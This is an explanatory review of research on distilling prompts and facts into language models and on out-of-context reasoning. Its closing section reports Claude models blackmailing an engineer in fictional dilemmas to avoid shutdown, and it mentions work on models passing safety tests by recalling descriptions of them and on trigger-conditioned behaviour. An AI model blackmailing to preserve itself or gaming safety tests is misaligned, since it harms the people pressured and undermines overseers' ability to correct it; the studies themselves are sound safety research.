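Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages to do this kind of reasoning with no documents in its prompt. They used a simplified hierarchy of 350 nonsense categories and built a second one with different names and partly different properties.

1. Gemini learned the facts by fine-tuning on 7,140 short documents from each hierarchy. The researchers mixed in Gemini's original instruction and reasoning data so that it would not lose those skills.
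2. It learned a style of reasoning from examples based on ten questions about the first hierarchy. A separate Gemini model wrote the examples. It knew the correct answers but had to write as if it were discovering them, with occasional mistakes and corrections.
3. It practised on 974 more questions about the first hierarchy, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

The instructions for the second stage assume the reversal curse holds, so the writer may "remember" a fact only while thinking about its subject. If it is thinking about France, it may recall that France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but it may not recall a sentence whose subject is the Eiffel Tower. When it can't find what it needs this way, it has to guess a candidate, think about that candidate and check.

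The last two stages did not use the second hierarchy, so performance on it shows whether the model learned a general way of using its knowledge or only the answers to one set of questions.

The researchers compared this model with models trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by augmentation, and with the original Gemini given the entire training set in its prompt. They also gave the fine-tuned and augmented models reinforcement learning without written reasoning, which raised their scores considerably. Without this step, any advantage for the reasoning model might have come from the rewards alone.

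Each test question asked for every valid completion. The main score was F1, which combines the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model listed. If four answers are correct and the model lists three, two of them correct, these shares are 2/3 and 1/2, and F1 is 0.57. A model can get a fair F1 by listing facts it saw in training while missing the one that requires a deduction. The researchers therefore also scored the held-out answers separately, with similar results.

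| Inference | First hierarchy | Second hierarchy (facts only) |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Reasoning close to prompting, well above augmentation | About the same |
| Non-strict reversals | Reasoning well above augmentation | About the same |
| Properties of a held-out category | Reasoning well above augmentation | About the same |
| Strict reversals | Augmentation above reasoning | Reasoning above augmentation but far below prompting |

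On the second hierarchy, the augmented model did no better than the fine-tuned one on any of these inferences. Even its lead on strict reversals in the first hierarchy probably came from added sentences that matched the test questions, as Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning, in contrast, carried over to facts the model had never practised reasoning about.

In the successful cases, which are syllogisms, non-strict reversals and the properties of a held-out category, the model can get from the question to the answer by using trained facts in their original direction. A model that writes "talvins are gruds" can go on to "gruds are abmes" and then to "abmes are rony". Some held-out-category questions instead ask for the category itself, as in "gruds include …". To answer "talvins", the model has to reverse the only relevant fact it has, and the researchers do not list this version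 among the clear successes.

### Proposing names and checking them

Chaudhry and colleagues examined strict reversals more closely using the fictional celebrities. Of the sixty people whose training sentences always put the name before the description, they used thirty for practice and the other thirty for the test. The fine-tuned model got none of the test questions right. The reasoning model got some right, and more with repeated attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low and it did much worse than prompting.

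In one successful answer, the model produces names, recalls the description that belongs to each and compares it with the question, without ever reversing a fact. Asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalls Cassidy Hammond, who designed a floating city, then Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards, and rejects both. It goes through more than twenty people this way before it comes to Dominic Mullins, recalls that he was the free-diver and stops soon afterwards.

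Going through candidate names and recalling each one's description can fail in two ways. The model may never produce the right name, or it may recall the wrong description for a name. In one answer, for example, it credits two people with the same series of mystery novels, although each description belongs to only one person. The method also becomes slower as the number of candidates grows. Going through 120 invented celebrities is feasible, but a model trained on a million biographies would need some other clue to narrow the search.

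The thirty test names might also have come up in the model's reasoning during practice, and rewarding a correct answer could then have reinforced what the model wrote about them. The researchers prevented this for the hierarchies by labelling the two sets of facts differently. They did not do so for the celebrities, but they think a large effect is unlikely because single-attempt accuracy on the celebrities was very close to that on strict reversals in the second hierarchy.

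Seo and Lim moved the checking from test time to the preparation of the training data. Their four teacher models were poor at naming a parent's child but good at recognising the parent when given the child. For each parent, they therefore listed candidate children and measured how probable the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is". The candidate with the highest average became the student's training answer.

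There were seventeen candidates for the child of the actress Susana Dosamantes. Scoring them in the direction of the question, from parent to child, picked Diego Luna, partly because his name is common in text. A correction for common names overshot and picked Odiseo Bichir, while scoring from the child's side picked her daughter, Paulina Rubio. The main test used facts that one of the teachers had already recognised from the child's side. In that test, scoring from the child's side chose a correct child for 91% of the parents, compared with 75% for the corrected scores. Students trained on these answers then named a correct child 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The advantage was about as large for 512 parents not selected this way.

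The student models no longer have to search when someone asks a question, but they can answer only the reverse questions that the developers prepared. Context distillation should make these questions easier to prepare, because a capable teacher with the document in its prompt can usually reverse a fact directly. The developers mainly need to include training questions that ask about each fact in both directions.

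## Does an instruction keep its effect after the prompt is removed?

An instruction that affects every answer in the same way usually keeps most of its effect after distillation, but a rule with several conditions keeps less, even after tens of thousands of training examples. Putting the original prompt back can lower the distilled model's score.

### Fixed styles and conditional rules

Suppose a library gives its chatbot two instructions:

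> End every reply with "Happy reading!"
>
> Charge twenty pence for each day a book is late. Children pay nothing, unless another reader has reserved the book.

The first instruction sets a fixed style. A student trained on a hundred questions gets the same ending a hundred times, and can learn to produce it regardless of the question. The second instruction is a conditional rule. The student has to work out who borrowed the book and whether someone else is waiting for it, because returning a book five days late costs one borrower a pound and another nothing.

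The first is therefore much easier to pass, and an average score can hide this. If ten of a hundred test questions concern children with unreserved books, a student that charges everybody scores 90% without having learned the exemption. Adding conditions also leaves fewer training examples for each case. Six yes/no conditions can produce 64 cases, so a hundred training questions would average fewer than two per case. A good test scores the exceptions separately and includes combinations of conditions that were not in the training data.

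A task instruction, such as "say whether this review is positive", falls between the two. It applies to every input, but the right answer depends on the input.

### Task instructions

Snell and colleagues distilled instructions of this middle kind in 2022, using TK-Instruct, a model with 11 billion weights that had already been trained on many language tasks. For each of ten new tasks, the teacher saw a description and four worked examples, two good and two bad, while the student saw only the raw input. The student's ROUGE-L score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, closing 75% of the gap to the teacher's 43.4. Some of that gain probably came from the worked examples rather than the description.

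The prompts could also include explanations of why an example answer was right or wrong. To isolate their effect, the researchers gave the student everything except the explanations. Across the ten tasks, students tended to gain more where the explanations had helped the teacher more (a correlation of 0.75), though on some tasks they gained nothing.

A further experiment tested whether a new instruction can replace an old one. Each of four classification tasks had a number, and the student had to perform the right task given only the number and the input. After distilling these pairings into the student, the researchers shuffled the numbers among the tasks and distilled again. Each number appeared only with its own task's inputs in one version, and with inputs from all four tasks in the other.

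| | Accuracy with the task's own number | Accuracy with another task's number (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the full instruction | 81% | – |
| Student before distillation | 49% | 48% |
| Student trained on separate inputs | 68% | 61% |
| Student trained on mixed inputs | 70% | 16% |

The student trained on separate inputs looked almost as good as the other until it received the wrong number. It had largely learned to recognise a task by its inputs, so it would pick a title for a short story regardless of the number. Only training on mixed inputs made a student follow the number. The student trained that way averaged 69% before the shuffle and 70% after it, so the new links replaced the old ones without reducing accuracy.

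The same model also learned a fixed style. The teacher's prompt was to finish negative film reviews on a positive note, and the student's was only to finish them. Distillation raised the student's score for positive endings, as rated by GPT-3, from 0.24 to 0.96, slightly above the teacher's 0.94. Distilling a neutral instruction raised it only to 0.34, so most of the change came from the instruction to be positive. The retained share is about 103%, compared with 75% for the task instructions, but the two scores measure very different things.

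### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Ye and colleagues distilled two of them. The medical prompt calls for careful, evidence-based answers with a rationale, and the safety prompt calls for a yes or no followed by a balanced explanation. Both mainly specify a fixed way of answering. The researchers tested them on multiple-choice medical questions and on judgements of whether a text was hateful or offensive.

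Distillation on the student's own text (on-policy) beat distillation on the teacher's text (off-policy) in five of the six comparisons below. Every student also beat its own teacher, so the retained shares are far above 100%.

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the four Llama runs with the same prompts and data and got much lower shares. The last column is calculated from its scores.

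| Prompt and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student | Retained share, on-policy | Retained share when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 218% | 84% |
| Medical, Llama 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 241% | 112% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 256% | – |
| Safety, Llama 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 193% | 35% |
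| Safety, Llama 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 135% | 98% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 250% | – |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of checkpoint. Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and averaged the three versions with the best test scores, while Wang, Chen and colleagues averaged the last three they evaluated. Llama 3B's starting score on the safety test, without a prompt, also differed, at 30.7% in the first study and 60.8% in the second. If half the texts were offensive, guessing would score about 50%, so many answers in the first study were probably in the wrong format.

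Neither set of shares measures how well the students followed instructions. A medical score depends only on whether the student chose the right option, so the student gets no credit for doing what the prompt asked, such as citing medical principles.

To check for damage to unrelated abilities, Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model into a 3-billion-weight one and gave the student the medical test. The student trained on-policy did as well as before training, and about four points better than the one trained off-policy. But when Wang, Chen and colleagues distilled the medical prompt into Llama 8B on-policy, the model's accuracy on the safety test fell substantially.

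Ye and colleagues also applied the method to notes that models had written about their earlier attempts at mathematics problems and games. On-policy distillation again performed better.

Medical and safety prompts suit on-policy training because they call for behaviour that a chat model often shows anyway. Hao and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the untrained student solved them in 128 attempts. On problems it solved in more than 60% of attempts, on-policy distillation passed on more of the teacher's advantage than off-policy distillation. On problems it never solved, on-policy distillation barely helped, while off-policy distillation still helped a lot. On-policy distillation uses the teacher only to evaluate text that the student writes, so the student can't learn the later parts of an unfamiliar answer until it starts producing the earlier parts. The same problem may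 arise with an instruction to do something the student never does unprompted.

### Putting the prompt back

Wang, Chen and colleagues found that showing a student the distilled prompt again often harms its performance, though it should make no difference if the student has absorbed the prompt. After on-policy distillation of the medical prompt, Llama 3B answered 74.8% of the questions on a 500-question test correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Restoring the prompt made about 58 of the roughly 374 correct answers wrong and corrected only about 11 wrong ones.

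The harm rate is the first group's share of the originally correct answers, here 15.7%. The untrained model scored 73.2% with the same prompt, so distillation made the model worse at using that prompt. The same was true in 10 of the 14 configurations tested.

The researchers trace this to the loss, which is computed only on the student's predictions without the prompt. The loss doesn't constrain what the student does with the prompt, but training changes the weights used in both cases.

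Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid c,x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid c,x)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary on-policy distillation. The second compares the student without the prompt to the same student with it. The bar marks the no-prompt prediction as a fixed target, so this term changes only the prediction with the prompt. The weight β was 0.5 in most runs. Each training step needs one extra pass through the model.

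Suppose the student gives the right option a probability of 0.9 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. Treating all other options as one, the second KL is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.23\ \text{nats},$$

which adds about 0.11 to the loss. A standard inequality also says that restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most the square root of half this KL. That gives 0.34 here, and the actual change is 0.30. Driving the second term towards zero therefore also limits the harm.

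The table gives accuracy, or games won, in per cent. In two of the game settings, a 4-billion-weight model taught a 1.7-billion-weight one.

| Task and student | Standard: no prompt | Standard: prompt restored | Standard: harm rate | Anchored: no prompt | Anchored: prompt restored | Anchored: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 8B | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 4.0 |
| Medical, Llama 3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
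| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| Medical, Qwen3 8B | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 2.4 |
| Safety, Llama 8B | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 4.2 |
| Safety, Llama 3B | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 2.0 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 2.8 |
| Safety, Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 3.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3 4B | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 8.1 |
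| Sokoban, Qwen3 1.7B | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3 4B | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 69.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3 1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 14.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 77.4 | 78.4 | 7.1 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 7.5 |

Anchoring lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 settings, by an average of 7.2 points across all 14, and it rarely reduced accuracy when the prompt was absent. But it lowered the score with the prompt in four of the five settings where restoring the prompt had still been helping. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, the smaller student's score with the prompt fell by 16 points. A model that completely ignored its prompt would have a harm rate of zero, so a low harm rate is a good sign only if the student has already learned what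 it could gain from the prompt.

The medical and safety prompts set a fixed manner of responding, and the mathematics prompt gives general advice such as checking the answer. The game prompts contain conditional rules. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, for example, the player can push the box only if the space behind it is free. The games have the largest harm rates, but conditional rules may not be the reason. A game takes several moves, so one changed move can lose it. The Sokoban prompt also includes a sequence of moves for one board, which could mislead the student on others.

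Some of the measured harm is also noise. In the games and mathematics tests, the models sampled their answers at random, so a second attempt without the prompt would also get some previously correct answers wrong. This probably explains much of the 15.9% for the smaller mathematics model, whose average accuracy hardly changed. The medical and safety tests used no random sampling, but Qwen3 8B still had a harm rate of 3.7% when its entire medical prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Llama 3B's 15.7% is too large to dismiss as noise, though each result comes from a single training run.

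Wang, Chen and colleagues compared other remedies on Llama 8B with the medical prompt. The most obvious remedy, training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, made accuracy with the prompt fall to about 66% after ten steps before it slowly recovered. The student with the prompt and the student without it can each be close to the teacher but differ from each other. Reversing the direction of the second KL divergence worked at first, but accuracy began to fall after about thirty steps and ended below that of standard distillation. Letting the anchor move during training removed most of the benefit.

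With the same teacher, larger students showed more harm on the safety task. They also wrote longer replies, averaging 97 tokens for the largest student and 80 for the smallest. The researchers suspect that small differences build up over a longer reply.

*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used off-policy training to distill prompts into a Llama 3 model. The prompts set fixed styles and formats, such as "always sad" or an order to repeat the user's words in reverse. Without the prompt, the students came within 8% of the prompted model on new questions, and adding it again often raised their scores further. Distilled personas also stayed stable through long conversations, while the effect of an ordinary prompt faded.

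The two findings may be compatible. Adding the prompt to a student that already behaves as if prompted may strengthen the behaviour. This would raise scores on a test of sadness, but not on medical questions, because a more strongly "analytical" answer is not more likely to be correct. The training methods also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Rules with several conditions

The best evidence on conditional rules comes from a study of policy documents, the long lists of business rules that customer-service models have to follow. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial policies in which every step of a task depends on if-else conditions nested one to three levels deep. They trained Qwen3-32B to complete the tasks without the policy document.

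This was not context distillation in the strict sense. The training text consisted of correct solutions with written reasoning, and no prompted teacher produced it. A second version first trained the model on text generated from the policy, including paraphrases, questions and simulated cases that require the rules. The percentages of tasks completed, with 30,000 solutions, were:

| Depth of the conditions | Policy in the prompt | Trained on solutions | Trained on policy text, then solutions |
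|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| 2 | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| 3 | 53 | 36 | 47 |

With one level of conditions, the model trained on solutions does almost as well as the prompted one. With three levels, it reaches about two thirds of the prompted score. Training on extra text that applies the rules to simulated cases closes much of that gap. The amount of data also matters a great deal, and with 1,000 solutions and no policy text, the model completed at most 3% of tasks, however many levels there were.

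The older Qwen2.5-32B completed 7% of the simplest tasks with the policy in its prompt, but 98% after training on 30,000 solutions. A prompted copy of that model would have been a very poor teacher, but training on correct solutions can teach the model a rule that it could not follow from its prompt.

With more worked solutions in its training data, the model that had also trained on policy text completed more tasks but became worse at answering questions about the policy. As the number of solutions grew from 1,000 to 30,000, its completion rate on the hardest tasks rose from 16% to 47%, while its score on the policy questions fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. The researchers suspect that many worked solutions lead the model to memorise ways of solving the tasks without understanding the rules behind them.

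This would explain why the model performed badly when its rules changed. It completed at most 25% of tasks when a new prompt altered some of the rules, and at most 8% when the prompt replaced the whole policy. The original model completed 53% with the policy in its prompt. A company that trains its refund rules into a model may therefore have to retrain the model when the rules change, as Snell and colleagues did with their task numbers.

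Changing a learned policy through the prompt is sometimes easier. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on policies about pictures of simple objects, such as what to reply if a scene contains a certain shape. Each policy was a decision tree with six levels. Before this training, the model was right 13% of the time with a text-only policy in its prompt. After training on worked reasoning, it was right 18% of the time without the policy in its prompt, and adding practice with rewards for correct answers brought this up to 78%. When a new prompt changed the conditions, the best model still got 59% right.

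Restoring the original policy to the prompt lowered scores here as well. One of the trained models scored 66% without its text-only policy and 35% with it. On policies that included example images, its score fell from 85% to 70%. This model had learned mainly from rewards, so the drop isn't limited to on-policy distillation.

### Deductions and instructions in the same experiment

No published study seems to put deductions and conditional instructions through the same distillation and report what share of each is retained, though a few come close.

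Bhargava and colleagues used the same method to distil both styles and news. They distilled two headlines about the arrest and release of Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, and asked twenty questions that tested recall of them. Accuracy was 5% before training, 77.5% after it and 80% with the headlines in the prompt, so training retained 97% of the prompted accuracy. They also distilled the news that a typhoon was hitting Japan, and the student then advised a user there to carry an umbrella. This advice required deduction, but the evidence is a handful of unscored sample answers.

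Snell and colleagues also distilled false facts into TK-Instruct, the model they used for task instructions and positive reviews. On reworded statements of the new facts, the student preferred the new answer 79% of the time, compared with 34% before training and 73% for the teacher. Again, the test covered restated facts and not deductions from them. The teacher's prompt also included an instruction to leave unrelated facts alone, but neither the teacher nor the student kept to it. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 80% for the untrained model, 58% for the teacher and 48% for the student.

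Tang and Yang compared new facts with a skill, but the skill was combining facts in several steps, not obeying an instruction.

A direct comparison of instructions and deductions would have to test more than one training method, because the best method may depend on what the context contains. On-policy distillation did better for system prompts, but *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation was consistently worse than off-policy distillation on two sets of questions about documents. An experiment that used only one of these methods could make instructions or deductions look more durable just because the method suited them better.

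A single handbook could supply the material for all the tests. The library's handbook might contain opening hours, a house style and the rule about fines. The researchers would train the student model on the same number of questions about each, but hold out some deductions from the opening hours and some combinations of borrower and reservation. They would also test whether the student could recall stated facts and recite the rule, to distinguish forgetting the handbook from being unable to apply it.

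## Can a model follow an instruction that it only read about in training?

A model can sometimes follow an instruction that it only read about in training, but far less reliably than when the instruction is in its prompt. In the best-known experiment, even small models learned to recall descriptions of a behaviour, but the largest model acted on them in fewer than half of the tests. Most successes involve behaviours the model could already perform, so training only had to link a name to them.

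One instruction in the library's handbook is to end every reply with "Happy reading!" A distilled student trains on replies that end this way, whereas a model fine-tuned on the handbook trains on the instruction without any example replies. The fine-tuned model needs out-of-context reasoning to follow the instruction, because neither the instruction nor any reasoning about it is in the prompt. This is harder than deducing a fact, because the model has to change how it answers questions that may have nothing to do with the handbook.

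### A chatbot that answers in German

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model could pass a safety test by recalling papers about the test from its training data. They studied a simpler ability that this would require. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit, and fine-tuned models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then tested the models with a hundred inputs per chatbot. Each prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input such as "What's the weather like?", and the model continued from there.

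In the first version, the training data contained 300 identical copies of each description. The largest GPT-3 behaved as described in at most 6% of the tests, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task.

The researchers then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked that none contained an example of the behaviour. The score rose to 17%. It isn't clear why paraphrases help so much. It may be that a model can memorize a repeated sentence without learning to connect the name to the behaviour in other wordings, and varied sentences are harder to memorize.

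The researchers also added demonstrations from three other chatbots that were not in the test. One spoke French, and in each of its fifty examples it first "thinks" that it is a French-speaking model and must respond in French, then does so. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 scored 37%. Demonstrations had no effect without paraphrases, but paraphrasing a tenth of the descriptions was enough to raise the score above the untrained model's. The demonstrations apparently taught the model to act on descriptions of chatbots, which helped only if it had learned the descriptions.

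The average hides large differences between the chatbots. These are the percentages of correct responses with paraphrases and demonstrations:

| Chatbot | Habit | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100 | 60 | 76 |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70 | 0 | 51 |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60 | 0 | 0 |
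| Narwhal | Labels a text positive or negative | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Quokka's habit is a fixed phrase, so the model only has to recall it. If the largest GPT-3 did as well on Quokka without demonstrations as with them, that one chatbot would account for 14 of the 17 points the model scored with paraphrases alone. Narwhal's 10% is well below the 50% a model would get by choosing "positive" or "negative" at random, so GPT-3 usually didn't attempt the task.

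The zero for Pangolin is surprising, because its German replies are the experiment's standard illustration. How much a trained description affects behaviour depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across seven prompt formats, the largest GPT-3's average ranged from 5% to 42%. In a harder test, the prompt referred to each chatbot indirectly, for example as "Latent's AI assistant", and separate training documents linked that phrase to the name. The best model averaged only 9%. Yet with one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German. As Berglund and colleagues argue, this is hard to explain unless the models combined the two descriptions, because the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

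### Recalling a description and acting on it

Larger models did better, with average scores of 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest. Part of this improvement did not come from recalling trained text, because larger models were also better at the same tasks with the description in the prompt. But all the models did worse without the description in the prompt, and the gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 than for the next largest.

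To find out where the smaller models failed, the researchers tested their recall of the descriptions with fifty prompts that were not in the training data. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest model did about as well as the largest. It could recall what Aardvark does but did not behave that way when prompted as Aardvark. Recall is therefore weak evidence of whether a small model will follow a rule.

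A description that has almost no visible effect may still matter later. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the descriptions and then used reinforcement learning to train it to write short film reviews as Pangolin. The reward for a reply *y* was

$$R(y)=\mathrm{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot \mathrm{german}(y),$$

where sentiment lies between 0 and 1, and german is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model trained without the descriptions of Pangolin learned to write very positive reviews and stopped improving at a reward of 0.94. It never discovered the bonus for German. The model that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

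Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, so it cannot reinforce German answers in a model that never gives them. If the descriptions led the model to answer in German once in every hundred replies, a thousand attempts would include ten German replies. Each would earn a reward about ten times higher than the rest, and training would quickly make them more common.

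The training data also included descriptions of a Spanish-speaking chatbot, but no examples of its replies. After the reinforcement learning, the model answered in Spanish as that chatbot only 0.15% of the time, up from 0.01%. It had learned to speak German as Pangolin, but had hardly learned to follow descriptions in general.

### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the inference in the other direction, from a chatbot's replies to which chatbot wrote them. This kind of inference is called abduction. It means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained.

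The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, a version of Albatross that gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these habits. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies showed one of the habits, and asked it to give its name and describe how it behaves.

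After German replies, GPT-4o was more likely to call itself Pangolin than before, and more likely to use that name than either of the others. It did poorly at identifying the other two chatbots, and replies full of words beginning with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three. Models not trained on the descriptions never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, so the name Pangolin must have come from that training.

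GPT-4o's success with Pangolin may not require much reasoning, because the training data repeatedly put "Pangolin" near "German" and a conversation in German could trigger the name by association. For Axolotl, the model first has to detect a pattern in the initial letters of the words, which no single word reveals. The models were better at describing the habits than at naming the chatbots, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt included the replies.

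In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on answers with a growing share of words beginning with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to at least 90% in the last. The model that had first been trained on the descriptions adopted Axolotl's habit of using such words more fully than one that had not. The descriptions made the later training more effective, as they had with the rewards for German.

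### One vector for many questions

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside a fine-tuned model and suggests why training can sometimes change behaviour so broadly. The study fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on examples that shared an unstated pattern. In one task, the model learned always to choose the safe option, or always the risky one, and then had to say whether it was cautious or risk-taking. In another, it learned the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and then had to name the city. In a third, it saw the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and had to describe it. These tasks all start from examples, so they bear on Pangolin only by analogy.

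A model's activations are the lists of numbers that represent the text as it passes through the layers. The researchers trained an adapter on a single layer, which adds a further list of numbers, a vector, to the activations at each token. In principle, this vector could be different for every text. To check, they compared the vectors at twenty tokens of a training example and twenty tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, using cosine similarity:

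$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. Its absolute value was close to 1 for almost all of the 780 pairs. The adapter had learned to push the activations along a single line, whatever the text, although the size or sign of the push could vary.

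Wang and colleagues then trained one fixed vector for each task, known as a steering vector, instead of an adapter. These vectors did as well as the adapters or better on the choices, cities and functions tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the invented name. They suggest that the model already has an internal direction for a concept such as caution, which it uses in many situations, and that training finds a vector that activates the concept. This would explain why the effect also appears in situations that were not in the training data. For the model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the adapter's vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But in the functions task, fixed vectors taken from the trained adapters worked less reliably than the adapters themselves, so adding a fixed vector only approximates what those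 adapters do.

A constant push could make a model follow the instruction "Answer in German", since the model can already write in German and the rule applies to every question. The library's rule about fines looks much harder to follow this way. If the model added the same vector *v* just before choosing its next word, each word's score would change by the same amount for every borrower. Raising the score of "nothing to pay" for children would therefore raise it equally for adults.

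A vector added in an earlier layer can have different effects on different prompts, because later layers process the result. In a fourth task, the model learned to make risky choices when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe ones otherwise. The researchers added the same vector every time, at the last token before the answer, and the model still made the right kind of choice on almost all new examples.

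Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. Leaving out some rescaling, the attention score of an earlier token depends on its key *k* and on the current activations *h*. Adding *v* changes the score as follows:

$$W(h+v)\cdot k = Wh\cdot k + Wv\cdot k$$

The extra term depends on *k*, so the same vector can direct attention to the trigger and leave the other tokens alone. Suppose ten earlier tokens all have a score of 0, so that each gets 10% of the attention. If the vector raises the trigger's score by 3, the trigger gets

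$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+9}\approx 69\%.$$

The attention stays evenly spread when the prompt has no trigger. The trigger's effect disappeared when the researchers restored the part of the attention calculation that the vector had changed, which supports this explanation.

A constant vector can therefore implement a rule with one condition if the prompt contains a clear cue. The library's exemption for children depends on two conditions, and this experiment gives no evidence that one vector could handle both. The model also learned its rule from examples with and without the trigger, which a description would not provide. It could not report the rule it had learned, and when asked about the trigger, it did worse than the original Gemma, whether the researchers had used an adapter or a fixed vector. This is the reverse of the Pangolin experiment, where small models could recall a rule but not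 follow it.

### Training Claude on its principles

The largest test of whether descriptions change behaviour comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The description used was the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which covers, for example, how to weigh helpfulness against other values.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, then on ordinary conversations. The documents looked like general training text, and the constitution does not directly mention the dilemmas. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the documents' benefits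 persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This effect is much stronger than the one GPT-3 showed with Pangolin, but the training did more than describe the behaviour. A story in which an AI system resists temptation and explains its reasons is close to a demonstration, even though it isn't laid out as a conversation with a user. The training also used far more text, with about 30 million tokens in one set of stories alone, compared with 300 short sentences for Pangolin.

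Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. The Pangolin experiment is a reason for caution, because its small models recalled the descriptions without acting on them. Training on more text might improve recall and reduce blackmail without one causing the other.

The model also has to apply the description to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to an actor with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but won't take any until he realises that he is Brad Pitt. Something similar seems to happen with Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the scenario gave the AI system another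 name.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations. In some, Claude behaves well in near-copies of the test dilemmas. In others, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after this training, averaged over three dilemmas.

| Training conversations | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
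| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
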